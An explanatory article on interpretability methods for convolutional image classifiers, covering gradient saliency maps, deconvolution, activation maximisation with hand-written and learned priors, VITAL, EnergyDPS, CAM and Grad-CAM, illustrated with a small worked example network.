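# Network-centric and data-centric interpretability methods: activation maximisation, Grad-CAM, layer-wise relevance propagation and excitation backprop

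## Two ways to study a trained network: ideal inputs and actual inputs

Network-centric and data-centric methods are two families of techniques for finding out what a trained neural network responds to. A network-centric method needs only the trained network. The best known, activation maximisation (AM), constructs an input, usually an image, that makes a chosen part of the network respond as strongly as possible. A data-centric method also needs actual inputs, such as photographs, which it runs through the network. Many data-centric methods, including Grad-CAM, layer-wise relevance propagation and excitation backprop, produce a heatmap that scores each pixel or region of an input by how much it contributed to the response.

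People use these methods because test accuracy does not show what a network relies on. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, warn that high accuracy can come from artefacts in the data. Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, list several artefacts that researchers have found, including watermarks in a standard set of photographs and coloured plasters in pictures of skin cancer. Reading the weights directly is hardly practical when a network like AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has 60 million trained parameters.

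### How an image becomes a class score

Most of the networks in this literature are convolutional networks, which take in an image and output one number per class. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) describe the usual design in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. A convolutional layer slides a set of small learned filters across the image. At each position, a filter multiplies the pixels under it by its weights and adds up the products. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) then applies the function max(z, 0) to the sum, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged. Many networks follow this with max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The next layer takes the result as its input, and after several rounds a few final layers combine everything into the class outputs.

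Applying one filter at every position produces a grid of responses, called a feature map, that is laid out like the image. Each filter and its feature map make up one channel of the layer. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) examines a variant of AlexNet that takes images of 227 by 227 pixels. The network's fifth convolutional layer has 256 feature maps of 13 by 13 cells, and each cell summarises a patch of the image many pixels wide.

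A "unit" is the quantity one chooses to study: a single neuron (one cell of one feature map), a channel, or the output for a class. A channel has a grid of responses, so researchers who want one number for it take the average or the maximum.

The output can be either a class's score or its probability. The network first computes a score for each class, and a final step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) recommends the score, because a class's probability can rise just because other classes' scores fall. If two classes have scores of 8 and 6, the first has a probability of about 0.88. If the second score drops to 3, the first class's probability rises above 0.99, even though its score is still 8.

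The forward pass computes the scores from the pixels, layer by layer. A backward pass starts at a chosen output and sends a signal back through the layers to the pixels.

A network small enough to work by hand makes these operations concrete, and will serve as the example network from here on. It has four pixels, x = (3, 1, 1, 2), which form two regions of two pixels each. One convolutional layer with two channels looks at each region in turn:

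| | Region 1: pixels 3 and 1 | Region 2: pixels 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Channel A = ReLU(2 × left + 1 × right) | ReLU(7) = 7 | ReLU(4) = 4 |
| Channel B = ReLU(−1 × left + 2 × right) | ReLU(−1) = 0 | ReLU(3) = 3 |

Channel A has the feature map (7, 4) and channel B has (0, 3). The class score S is the sum of A minus the sum of B, so A counts as evidence for the class and B as evidence against it. Here, S = 11 − 3 = 8. The network has no biases, the constants that most real networks add to each weighted sum.

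### The gradient as the simplest heatmap

A backward pass can compute the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, which is how fast the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Together, these derivatives make up the gradient, which Simonyan and colleagues displayed as a map over the image.

The reasoning starts from a linear model, S(I) = w·I + b, in which the size of each weight measures how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function (the first-order Taylor expansion) approximates it near a given image, and its weights are the derivatives of S at that image. The heatmap shows the absolute values of these derivatives. A colour pixel has one derivative each for red, green and blue, and the map keeps the largest in magnitude.

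In region 1 of the example network, channel B outputs zero and stays at zero under a small change to the pixels, so the derivatives are channel A's weights, 2 and 1. In region 2 both channels are active and B's output is subtracted from the score, so the derivative is 2 − (−1) = 3 for the left pixel and 1 − 2 = −1 for the right. The full gradient is (2, 1, 3, −1), and the heatmap, which drops the signs, is (2, 1, 3, 1). Raising the third pixel from 1 to 1.1 lifts the score from 8 to 8.3, as the derivative predicts. But the heatmap gives the second and fourth pixels the same value, although brightening the second raises the score and brightening the fourth lowers it. The derivatives also predict the score only for small changes. Once the second pixel passes 1.5, channel B switches on in region 1, and brightening that pixel further lowers the score.

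Montavon and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that the gradient explains changes in the score but not the score itself. For a network that detects cars, it shows what would make the image more or less of a car, but the viewer probably wanted to know what makes it a car at all. In the example network, the gradient ranks the third pixel highest. Multiplying each derivative by the pixel's value gives (6, 1, 3, −2), which puts the first pixel well ahead and adds up to 8, the class score. Montavon and colleagues show that these products always sum to the class score in ReLU networks without biases, whereas the values in a gradient heatmap need not.

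The saliency map located objects fairly well for a method that needs so little computation. Simonyan and colleagues took the most salient 5 per cent of pixels as a sample of the object's colours and the least salient 30 per cent as a sample of the background's. A colour segmentation program used these samples to outline the object, and they drew a box around the outline. In the 2013 localisation contest of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, this had a top-five error of 46.4 per cent. The winner had an error of 29.9 per cent, but its network had learned from object locations as well as labels, while theirs had learned only from labels. Part of their result was due to the segmentation, which they added because the saliency map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object.

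### Looking for the inputs a unit prefers

A heatmap concerns one image. The oldest way to learn what a unit responds to in general is to show it many images and note which ones excite it. In the 1950s the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did this with a cat, recording the firing of cells in its visual cortex while showing it images on a screen. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey of the field, presents the experiment as a classic case of studying what a neuron codes for. The same procedure is easy to apply to an artificial network by running every image of a dataset through it, recording the unit's response to each, and keeping the images with the highest responses.

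Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, started with the dataset images that most strongly activate a unit, but found them hard to interpret. There is no rule for how many images to keep, and no obvious way to work out what they have in common. Only part of each image may have caused the response, and it is hard to tell which part by looking. Since the unit's preferred pattern need not be an image from the dataset, they instead held the network's weights fixed and used gradient ascent to look for an input, among all those of a given overall magnitude, that strongly activates the unit. They named this method activation maximisation.

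Zeiler and Fergus kept the dataset and went after the question of which part. They objected to Erhan's method that a single optimal pattern gives no information about a unit's invariances, meaning the changes in the input that leave its response intact. Several real images can show that, provided one can see what the unit picked up in each. Their tool for this was deconvolution, which projects one activation back to the pixels:

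1. Run the image forward and record, for every pooling neighbourhood, where the maximum was. These records are the "switches".
2. Choose one activation and set all others in its layer to zero.
3. Going down a layer, put each value back at the position the switch recorded, apply a ReLU, and spread the result over the layer below through the same filter weights that the forward pass used.
4. Repeat until the signal reaches the pixels.

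In the example network, which has no pooling, the activation of 7 in channel A sends 14 to the first pixel and 7 to the second.

Zeiler and Fergus did this for the nine strongest activations of each feature map they displayed. For one map in the fifth layer, the nine image patches appear to have little in common, but the projections all show grass in the background. They checked the method by sliding a grey square across an image. Activity in the feature map fell sharply when the square covered the structure that the projection had shown.

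Deconvolution is nearly the same computation as the gradient. Simonyan and colleagues compared the two for each layer type and found that they differ only at the ReLU. The gradient lets a signal pass if the unit was active on the forward pass, while deconvolution lets it pass if the signal coming down is positive. In the example network, when a signal of 1 is sent down from the class score, channel A receives +1 in both regions and channel B receives −1. The gradient blocks B's signal in region 1, where B was inactive, and keeps it in region 2. Deconvolution blocks both negative signals, so for any four input pixels it produces the same map, (2, 1, 2, 1), which is two copies of channel A's filter.

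In a network made only of convolutions and ReLUs, the image affects a deconvolution only through the position and strength of the starting activation. In a network with max pooling, the switches carry all other information specific to the image. This fits an experiment in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), where deconvolution produced no sharp, recognisable structure for the higher layers of a network without max pooling. The paper's remedy was guided backpropagation. Hartley (2021) explains in *An Investigation into Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* that this method applies both tests at each ReLU: the unit must have been active and the backward signal must be positive.

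### Where the dividing line runs

Yosinski and colleagues named the two approaches when they divided past attempts to interpret single units into "dataset-centric" methods, which need a trained network and data to run through it, and "network-centric" methods, which need only the network. Their dataset-centric examples were deconvolution and finding the images that most activate a unit. Their network-centric example was the synthesised images of Erhan and colleagues. "Data-centric" is a more useful name for the first group, since a heatmap can be made from a single photograph that belongs to no dataset.

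Both kinds of method use the network's weights. Deconvolution multiplies by the same filters as the forward pass, and the gradient of a class score depends on every weight between the input and the score. The methods differ in whether they use an actual input. This difference can be small. Simonyan and colleagues use the same derivative for both purposes. They compute it at a given photograph and display it as a heatmap, and they also apply it repeatedly to an image that starts out blank, producing a picture of the class that doesn't correspond to any particular photograph.

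The choice between ideal and actual inputs affects what one can find. A search through a dataset returns only what the dataset contains, and *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of methods for studying the inside of networks, names this as a limit of all dataset-based methods. Even a suitable dataset can mislead if one looks only at the images that activate a channel most strongly. Yosinski and colleagues describe a channel whose top nine images suggest that it detects dog faces. When their software showed the channel's response to a live camera feed, the channel also responded to flowers on a blanket. The synthesised images for the channel partly showed the flowers, but none of the top nine images did.

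Montavon and colleagues draw a similar distinction between interpretation and explanation. An interpretation maps an abstract concept, such as a class the network has learned, into a form that people can make sense of, such as an image. An explanation is the collection of features in a given example that contributed to the decision about it. They also describe trying to move from interpretation to explanation by adding to activation maximisation a penalty for straying from a given image. As the penalty grows, the synthesised image turns into the given one and the viewer learns nothing new. They argue that explaining a single example requires a different kind of analysis, which asks which of its features make it representative of the class.

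The other pair of terms is global and local. In Mumuni and Mumuni's survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2025), global explanations concern a model's general behaviour and local ones concern individual predictions, though some methods provide both.

For the four main methods here, the three pairs of terms line up, with activation maximisation as network-centric, interpretation and global, and heatmaps as data-centric, explanation and local. Top-activating images don't fit this pattern, because they require actual inputs yet describe a unit in general. Bykov and colleagues accordingly class both real and synthesised preferred inputs as global. One of their examples is the "Siberian husky" score of a common ImageNet classifier. Among the validation photographs, the highest-scoring image shows several dogs and belongs to the class "dogsled", and pictures with snowy backgrounds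 also tend to score high. Running photographs through the network thus produced a finding about the class score as a whole. Because a single top image can mislead, Bykov and colleagues split the dataset into blocks and take the highest-scoring image from each.

The use of these terms has also changed. Hartley contrasts "network-centric" with "input-centric" and calls any method for understanding the model as a whole network-centric, including methods that pass an entire dataset through it. Under this definition, top-activating images are network-centric rather than data-centric.

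Network-only methods can also use some information from data. Erhan and colleagues rescaled their synthetic input after each step to the average magnitude of the examples in the dataset, and Simonyan and colleagues added the mean training image to their finished pictures. Both methods are still network-centric in Yosinski's sense, because they use only summary statistics and pass no actual example through the network.

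## Activation maximisation: synthesising the input a unit prefers

Activation maximisation turns the question of what a unit responds to into an optimisation problem, which Yosinski and colleagues write as

x* = argmax [ a(x) − R(x) ]

Here a(x) is the unit's activation on input x, and R(x) is a penalty that is larger for unwanted inputs, such as images with extreme pixel values. "Argmax" means the x that makes the expression in brackets largest, so the result is itself an input and can be viewed if it is an image. When the unit is a class score, x* is a prototype of the class.

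### The search, step by step

No formula gives x* for a deep network, so the search climbs towards it:

1. Start from an arbitrary image, usually random noise.
2. Run the image forward through the network and record the unit's activation.
3. Run a backward pass from the unit to the pixels, which gives the derivative of the activation with respect to each pixel.
4. Change every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation: x ← x + η ∂a/∂x, where η is the step size. Apply the penalty in the same step.
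5. Repeat until the activation stops rising, or for a fixed number of steps.

Training a network uses the same machinery, except that there the gradient changes the weights and the inputs stay fixed.

Gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum, so Erhan and colleagues ran each search from nine random starting points, on networks trained on handwritten digits and on small patches of natural images. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern. They also fed each pattern to the other units and found that it mostly activated the unit it was optimised for.

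In the example network, suppose we maximise the class score S minus a penalty of 0.5 times the sum of the squared pixel values. The penalty's derivative with respect to each pixel is the pixel's value, so each step adds η(∇S − x) to the input x. Take η = 0.5 and start all four pixels at 1. Both channels are then active in both regions, and the gradient of S is (3, −1, 3, −1). The first step leads to (2, 0, 2, 0), where channel B is off. The next two lead to (2, 0.5, 2, 0.5) and (2, 0.75, 2, 0.75). The score rises from 4 to 8, 9 and 9.5, and the search converges to x* = (2, 1, 2, 1), with a score of 10. Starting every pixel at −1 would fail because neither channel is active there, so the gradient of S is zero and the penalty only shrinks the input towards zero.

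The prototype x* consists of two copies of channel A's filter and scores higher than the actual image (3, 1, 1, 2), which scores 8. But x* was computed without using that image, so we cannot learn from it that the first pixel mattered most in the image, or that channel B lowered the image's score by 3.

### Why an unrestrained search produces noise

Without the penalty, the example network has no best input. It has no biases, so doubling every pixel doubles the score, and the search would never end. If the pixels have a fixed range, the search tends to push them to the limits of that range. Yosinski and colleagues list extreme pixel values among the common faults of unregularised images, along with high-frequency patterns (fine detail that alternates over a few pixels) and scattered copies of a motif with no overall structure.

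A unit can respond strongly to an image that a person would not recognise as anything, partly because images have so many pixels. A colour image of 227 by 227 pixels has about 155,000 values. Near any given image, the activation is roughly a linear function of these values, so tiny changes to many values with non-zero derivatives can add up to a large response. Barely visible changes can make a classifier mislabel a photograph for the same reason.

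That explains why the patterns are unrecognisable, but not why they are so fine-grained. In the first layer of the networks Yosinski and colleagues measured, the five lowest-frequency edge filters had an average activation of 90, and the five highest-frequency ones an average of 5.4. They tentatively suggest that the weaker signals may need larger connection weights to influence the second layer. On the backward pass, those larger weights would multiply the gradient, so it would change fine detail more than coarse shapes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, point to a different cause. Pooling, and convolutions that move several pixels at a time, leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. They add that nobody fully understands the effect.

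Some of this noise may be part of what the unit detects rather than an artefact. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, note that networks can generalise well by using textures and high-frequency features that people may not recognise. Every remedy below removes noise by making the image more natural, and so risks removing these features too.

### Restraints written by hand

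Yosinski and colleagues found it easier to regularise with an operator than with a penalty function. After each gradient step, an operator r replaces the image with a slightly tamer version of itself:

x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x)

They tried four:

- **L2 decay** multiplies every pixel by a number a little below one. This keeps a few extreme pixels from dominating the image.
- **Gaussian blur** smooths the image every few steps and so suppresses high frequencies.
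- **Clipping by norm** sets a pixel to zero if its red, green and blue values are jointly small. After decay and blurring, most pixels still hold some faint pattern, and this operator clears the areas the unit does not need.
- **Clipping by contribution** sets a pixel to zero if removing it would hardly change the activation. Testing each pixel separately would take one forward pass per pixel, so they estimate the change by multiplying the pixel's value by its derivative.

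The operators work better together than alone. Yosinski and colleagues looked at the results of 300 random combinations of settings and kept four that complemented one another. Their favourite relied mostly on blur, with width 1 applied every four steps, almost no decay and no clipping. They report that one can nearly always guess which class a unit stands for from a set of such images. But because they chose the settings that made the images look recognisable, the images are weak evidence that the network represents gorillas as we do.

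Blurring also weakens real edges, because they too are high-frequency detail. Olah and colleagues describe an alternative that suppresses patterns dependent on exact pixel positions. Before each step, they shift, rotate or rescale the image by a small random amount. Such patterns lose their effect when the image moves, while an eye or a wheel still excites the unit, so over many steps only features like eyes and wheels build up. Even small transformations help a great deal.

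Researchers also change the variables of the search, adjusting the strengths of the waves that make up the image (its Fourier components) instead of its pixels. They scale these components so that all frequencies carry equal energy. The possible images and their activations stay the same, but the search takes a different route and may reach a different peak. Zhu and Cangelosi combined random transformations with a Fourier search on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, a newer design that uses a mechanism called attention to relate image patches to one another. The method worked on all four, producing red and black spots for the ladybird class, but the small convolutional network MobileNet tended to repeat the motif in clusters, and the transformer's images were more diffuse.

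### Priors learned from data

A hand-written rule captures only crude facts about natural images. The next step is to learn from data what images look like. Montavon and colleagues describe this as adding an "expert", a model p(x) that estimates how probable an input is, and then maximising

log p(class | x) + log p(x)

By Bayes' rule, this sum equals log p(x | class), up to a constant and modelling errors. The prototype is therefore the most probable input of its class, whereas the plain search returns whatever input the classifier assigns to that class with the highest probability.

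The result depends heavily on how closely the expert fits its data. With no expert, or a very coarse one, the search maximises the classifier's response alone and may end up far from any real input. With an overfitted expert, the search mostly maximises the expert. Montavon and colleagues warn against overfitting when the purpose is to validate a model, because the expert can hide the model's faults. Suppose a classifier recognises horses by a watermark in the corner of the photographs. An expert fitted closely to photographs without watermarks gives any image with one a very low probability, so the search returns a realistic horse with no watermark and doesn't reveal the fault. For validation, they consider a slightly underfitted expert sufficient, such as one that merely favours natural colours. Someone who already trusts the classifier and wants to learn about the class should instead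 avoid underfitting.

High-quality density models are hard to build and to maximise. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, avoided the problem with a generator, a network G that turns a short list of numbers, the code y, into a realistic image. They search for the code instead of the image:

y* = argmax [ a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖ ]

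The gradient passes from the unit back to the image, then through the generator G to the code, while both networks stay fixed. The search can produce only images that G can generate, and the final image is G(y*). Their generator had been trained to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the features of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet.

The pictures were far more realistic than earlier ones, but the realism could have come from the generator rather than the network being studied. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by training three new networks on 2,000 classes each. Half the classes contained normal photographs. The other half contained altered ones, which were cut into quarters and shuffled for the first network, given swapped colour channels for the second, and blurred for the third. With the same generator, units for the normal classes produced normal-looking pictures, and units for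 the altered classes produced cut-up, miscoloured or blurry ones. The pictures therefore depended on the network being studied as well as the generator.

However, the test covers only distortions that the generator can draw. Nguyen and colleagues also found that the generator rendered human and animal faces badly, and that the pictures got worse as the network under study differed more from CaffeNet. The generator can therefore cause a poor picture or contribute to a good one. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, avoid generators because a face-shaped result might reflect what the generator learned about faces.

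Olah and colleagues place all these methods on a spectrum from unregularised search, which produces noisy images, to searching a dataset for the images that excite a unit most. Each stronger prior moves the method towards the dataset end. The images get more realistic, but the method loses the advantage that made synthesis attractive, which was separating what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause in photographs. For example, Nguyen and colleagues argue that if an image synthesised for a lawnmower class includes grass, one can be more confident that the unit responds to grass. That inference is safe only to the extent that the prior does not itself favour lawnmowers with grass over lawnmowers without it.

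### Real images inside the search: VITAL and EnergyDPS

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, go further in this direction and abandon maximisation. They collect reference images for a unit, run them through the network, and look for an image whose activations are distributed like those of the references. For a class, they use 50 random training photographs of it, and for a unit inside the network, they use the image patches that activate it most.

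For each channel, the comparison sorts the activations in the synthetic image's feature map and in each reference image's, averages the sorted reference lists, and penalises the squared differences between that average and the synthetic image's list. In the example network, suppose the actual image (3, 1, 1, 2) is the only reference. Its sorted feature maps are (4, 7) for channel A and (0, 3) for channel B, while the prototype (2, 1, 2, 1) gives (5, 5) and (0, 0). Matching would push one of A's two equal activations up to 7 and the other down to 4, which breaks up the repetition. Görgün and colleagues want this because conventional methods tend to fill the image with copies of one motif.

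But matching would also activate channel B, although B counts against the class. It would also reproduce backgrounds from the reference images, such as the grass around an animal. For units inside the network, Görgün and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by its relevance to the unit, which they compute with layer-wise relevance propagation, itself a heatmap method. For class scores, the relevance weights are optional. In the supplement to *VITAL*, the picture for "agaric" shows a whole mushroom without the weights, but little more than the cap and the colour of the spores with them. Those are apparently the parts the classifier uses. People find the whole mushroom easier to understand, but the partial one is closer to how the network classifies images.

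Sorting also discards positions, so in the example, the image with its two regions swapped, (1, 2, 3, 1), matches the reference perfectly. The real method compares several layers, some of which respond to larger structures. According to the supplement, however, the matching still loses local detail and produces unrealistic anatomy, as in the supplement's picture of a Persian cat.

Models recognise VITAL's images far more often than those of MACO, a 2023 method that holds the strength of each frequency at its level in natural images. ResNet50, a common image classifier, assigned 99.9 per cent of VITAL's class images to the intended class, compared with 29 per cent of MACO's. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, recognised 67 per cent of VITAL's images, 13 per cent of MACO's and 69 per cent of real photographs.

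Another experiment in the supplement shows how much of this readability comes from the reference images. As Görgün and colleagues corrupted the references more heavily, CLIP's recognition rate for the synthesised images fell from 67 to 47 per cent, while ResNet50, the classifier under study, still assigned more than 99 per cent of them to the right class. The images made from clean references were therefore easier to read because of the photographs. By Yosinski's definition, VITAL is not a network-centric method, because it requires running real images through the network.

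Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object to looking for a single best image. Maximising a(x) − R(x) finds the peak of a probability distribution, and in high dimensions the peak can look nothing like a typical sample. For example, if we draw 155,000 pixel values independently from a bell curve centred on mid-grey, the most probable image is uniform grey, but every image we draw is full of speckle.

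Zhou and colleagues instead draw samples from a reweighted distribution of natural images:

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β a(x))

Images that excite the unit become more frequent, and β controls by how much. With β = 1, the probability of an image with an activation of 2, relative to one with an activation of 0, rises by a factor of about 7.4. Among all distributions that reach a given average activation, this one is closest to the distribution of natural images in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another.

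The EnergyDPS sampler uses a diffusion model, which generates images by starting from noise and removing it step by step. At each step, the model predicts the finished image. EnergyDPS computes the gradient of the unit's activation on that prediction and uses it to adjust the sample towards higher activation. This produces several plausible images per unit instead of one extreme image.

Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on 100 features of the vision model DINOv3, which they had extracted with a variant of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a layer's activity into more interpretable parts. EnergyDPS scored 0.58 on an automatic measure of image quality and MACO scored 0.42, and raters also found the EnergyDPS images easier to interpret. The two methods produced similar activations (16.2 for EnergyDPS and 16.5 for MACO), so the better images did not come with a much weaker response.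 Similar activations do not show that the images contain everything the feature responds to. Zhou and colleagues concede that a natural-image prior may miss evidence that the model uses but that never occurs in photographs. Sampling is also slower than an ordinary search.

### Tying the prototype to one image

If real images can steer the search, one could try to steer it with the single image one wants to understand. Montavon and colleagues tried this with their penalty for straying from a given image. This localisation term is proportional to the squared distance from a reference image x₀, so for the example network the objective becomes

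S(x) − 0.5‖x‖² − k‖x − x₀‖²

with x₀ = (3, 1, 1, 2).

| k | Best input | Class score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1, 2, 1) | 10 |
| 0.5 | (2.5, 1, 1.8, 0.9) | 10.5 |
| 2 | (2.8, 1, 1.4, 1.4) | 9.4 |
| 10 | (2.95, 1, 1.10, 1.86) | 8.3 |
| towards infinity | (3, 1, 1, 2) | 8 |

At k = 0.5 the result is still a kind of prototype, a version of the image with the evidence against the class removed. By k = 10 the term almost entirely determines the result.

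The little information that remains is in the difference between x and x₀. Without the penalty on the norm, that difference equals the gradient of the score divided by 2k. At k = 10 it is (0.1, 0.05, 0.15, −0.05), which is the gradient at the actual image, (2, 1, 3, −1), divided by 20. A tightly localised search is therefore a roundabout way of computing a gradient heatmap, and it has the same weaknesses.

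### What a best input leaves out

A single synthesised image can mislead when a unit responds to several things. Olah and colleagues show a unit whose synthesised image looks like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. They then optimised several images together, adding a term that rewards differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, but they shared a fur texture. Dataset examples broadly confirmed the texture's role, and included a spoon with a similar texture and colour. Images for another unit showed cats and foxes but also cars. However, rewarding differences can introduce features unrelated to the unit.

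These results seem to conflict with those of Erhan and colleagues, who found that nearly all of their nine starting points led to one pattern. However, their networks were small and had been trained on digits and tiny patches. Variety in the training data seems to matter. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that some classes, such as "school bus", produced fragments and odd angles instead of a whole object. Only 2 per cent of the school bus photographs showed a standard view. When they moved the standard views into their own class and trained a new network, the unit for that class produced complete buses with wheels and windows.

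The image that produces the strongest activation is not necessarily the most recognisable. Bladon and Bent applied activation maximisation to TRIBE v2, a model that predicts human brain activity from video, sound and text. They searched for still images that would maximise the predicted activity of particular brain regions, with five random starts for each. For the fusiform face area, which responds mainly to faces, all five images contained facial features, but the clearest face they obtained did not have the highest activation. The highest predicted response was 0.34, about four times the 0.08 for a photograph of a face, though this ratio is rough because they used only one photograph. Still, the result fits the finding of Nguyen and colleagues that a unit's activation did not correlate with how recognisable its image was. Bladon and Bent recommend choosing representative images by eye,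 which gives clearer pictures but makes the choice depend on the viewer's expectations.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, ask what a user can conclude from a unit's preferred input even if the search for it works perfectly. They suppose that the user knows the inputs with the highest and lowest activation, and both activations, and wants to predict the response to a new input. Guessing the midpoint of the range is never wrong by more than half the range, and they prove that for neural networks in general no method can guarantee a smaller error. Knowing that the function is monotonic, meaning that it never falls as its inputs rise, does not help. For example, a function of a single pixel that climbs from 0 to 1 might stay near 0 until the very end or jump to nearly 1 at the start, and its extremes are the same either way. Among the kinds of function they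 study, full guarantees exist only for constant functions and for straight lines in one variable.

In the example network, removing channel B or making its weight in the score ten times as large does not change the prototype if the penalty stays the same. The prototype is still (2, 1, 2, 1) and still scores 10, because B is inactive at that input. The actual image, however, scores 8 in the original network, 11 without B and −19 with the enlarged weight. Inspecting the prototype therefore cannot distinguish the three networks.

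These worst-case results rule out a guarantee for arbitrary networks but leave open how often a visualisation misleads in practice. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also tested Inception-V1, an ordinary image classifier, with images synthesised by the method of Olah and colleagues. If a synthesised cat explains how the network processes cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats throughout the network. They measured this similarity layer by layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The synthesised images scored close to 0 for about the first two thirds of the layers, and the similarity rose only in the last third.

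Geirhos and colleagues accept that a prototype need not share low-level detail with photographs, but the mismatch extends into layers that supposedly respond to parts of objects. A method like VITAL might well do better on this test, but partly because it is designed to fit intermediate activations to those of photographs. Geirhos and colleagues also show that someone able to alter a model can make its visualisations misleading while keeping its behaviour on natural images almost the same. They recommend using synthesised images to form hypotheses about a unit, and testing those hypotheses by other means, including real images.

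## Grad-CAM: a region map from the last convolutional layer

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) shows which regions of a particular photograph, though not which single pixels, raised its class score. A synthesised prototype does not show this. Grad-CAM adds up the feature maps of a late convolutional layer into one coarse heatmap, using the gradient to weight each map. It grew out of class activation mapping (CAM), which works only on networks whose final layers have a particular structure.

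### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, worked with networks that end in global average pooling. This operation replaces each feature map of the last convolutional layer with its average, and the class score is a weighted sum of the averages. Let Aₖ(i, j) be the value of channel k in cell (i, j), Z the number of cells in a feature map, and wₖ the weight of channel k for the class. Then

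S = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j) = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ [ Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j) ]

The two forms differ only in the order of summation. The bracket in the second form is the contribution of one cell, and the grid of these contributions is the class activation map. The map's average is the class score, so the map shows exactly where the score came from, at the resolution of the last layer. For a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlights the round upper part, and the map for "palace" highlights the flat lower part.

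But many networks of the time, including AlexNet, had no such ending. They passed the last feature maps through fully connected layers, where every cell has its own weights, so there was no single weight per channel. Zhou and colleagues replaced the final layers of three networks with a convolutional layer and global average pooling, then retrained them on 1.3 million images. The share of images for which the top class was wrong rose from 31.2 to 33.4 per cent for VGGnet and from 42.6 to 51.1 per cent for AlexNet. Adding two more convolutional layers reduced AlexNet's error to 44.9 per cent. The resulting map also explains the rebuilt network, not the original.

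### From learned weights to averaged gradients

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need to rebuild anything. They take the weight of a channel from the gradient:

1. Run the image forward and keep the feature maps of the chosen convolutional layer.
2. Run a backward pass from the class score, before softmax, down to that layer. This gives a derivative for every cell of every feature map.
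3. Average the derivatives over each feature map to get one weight per channel: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j).
4. Add up the weighted feature maps and set negative totals to zero: L(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j) ).
5. Enlarge the result to the size of the image by interpolation, and rescale it for display.

The ReLU keeps only the cells that, on balance, raise the class score. Negative cells probably belong to other objects in the picture, and leaving them in raised the error in locating objects from about 60 to 75 per cent.

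On a network with the final layers that CAM requires, Grad-CAM produces the same map as CAM, except that it applies a ReLU. The derivative of the score with respect to every cell of channel k is wₖ/Z, so averaging over the cells leaves it unchanged. Rescaling the map then removes the factor 1/Z.

The example network ends this way, since summing a channel over two regions is the same as doubling its average. The derivative of the score is 1 for each cell of channel A and −1 for each cell of channel B, so the channel weights are (1, −1).

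| | Region 1 | Region 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Channel A, weight 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Channel B, weight −1 | 0 | 3 |
| Grad-CAM value | 7 − 0 = 7 | 4 − 3 = 1 |

The two values add up to the class score of 8. Copying each value to the pixels in its region gives the heatmap (7, 7, 1, 1). Multiplying each pixel by its derivative gave (6, 1, 3, −2) earlier, which adds up to the same 7 and 1 within the regions, so Grad-CAM gets the regional totals right here. But it cannot show that the first pixel supplied six of the seven units in region 1, or that region 2 has a low value because contributions of 3 and −2 nearly cancel.

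The backward pass can start from any output that has a gradient, so the method is not limited to classifiers. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to a network that answers questions about pictures. One picture showed a fire hydrant with a red body and a yellow cap, and the network scored each possible answer to a question about the hydrant's colour. The map for "red" covered the lower part, the map for "yellow" covered the cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant.

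### Why the last convolutional layer

Units in deeper layers tend to respond to larger and more meaningful patterns, such as parts of objects, but fully connected layers lose the layout of the image. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore expected the last convolutional layer to be the best compromise. When they moved to shallower layers of VGG-16, a 16-layer version of VGGnet, the maps got progressively worse.

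Grad-CAM maps are coarse because they have the resolution of the last convolutional layer. In VGG-16, that layer's feature maps have 14 by 14 cells, so for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, neighbouring cells are 16 pixels apart. When Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps as a starting point for outlining objects, the outlines missed thin structures such as bicycle frames.

Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, turn this limit into a rule for choosing layers. Because a map has one value per cell, they recommend adding a layer with a finer grid when the target covers fewer than about four cells. They tested the rule on everyday photographs and on brain scans in which tumours fill a few per cent of the image. Combining layers raised the share of maps whose brightest point fell on the target by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects and by 1 point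 for the largest.

### What the averaging discards

Grad-CAM gives each channel the same weight everywhere in the image. This is correct for networks that end the way CAM requires. In other networks, the later layers may treat the same pattern differently depending on where it occurs, and the averaging in step 3 removes that difference.

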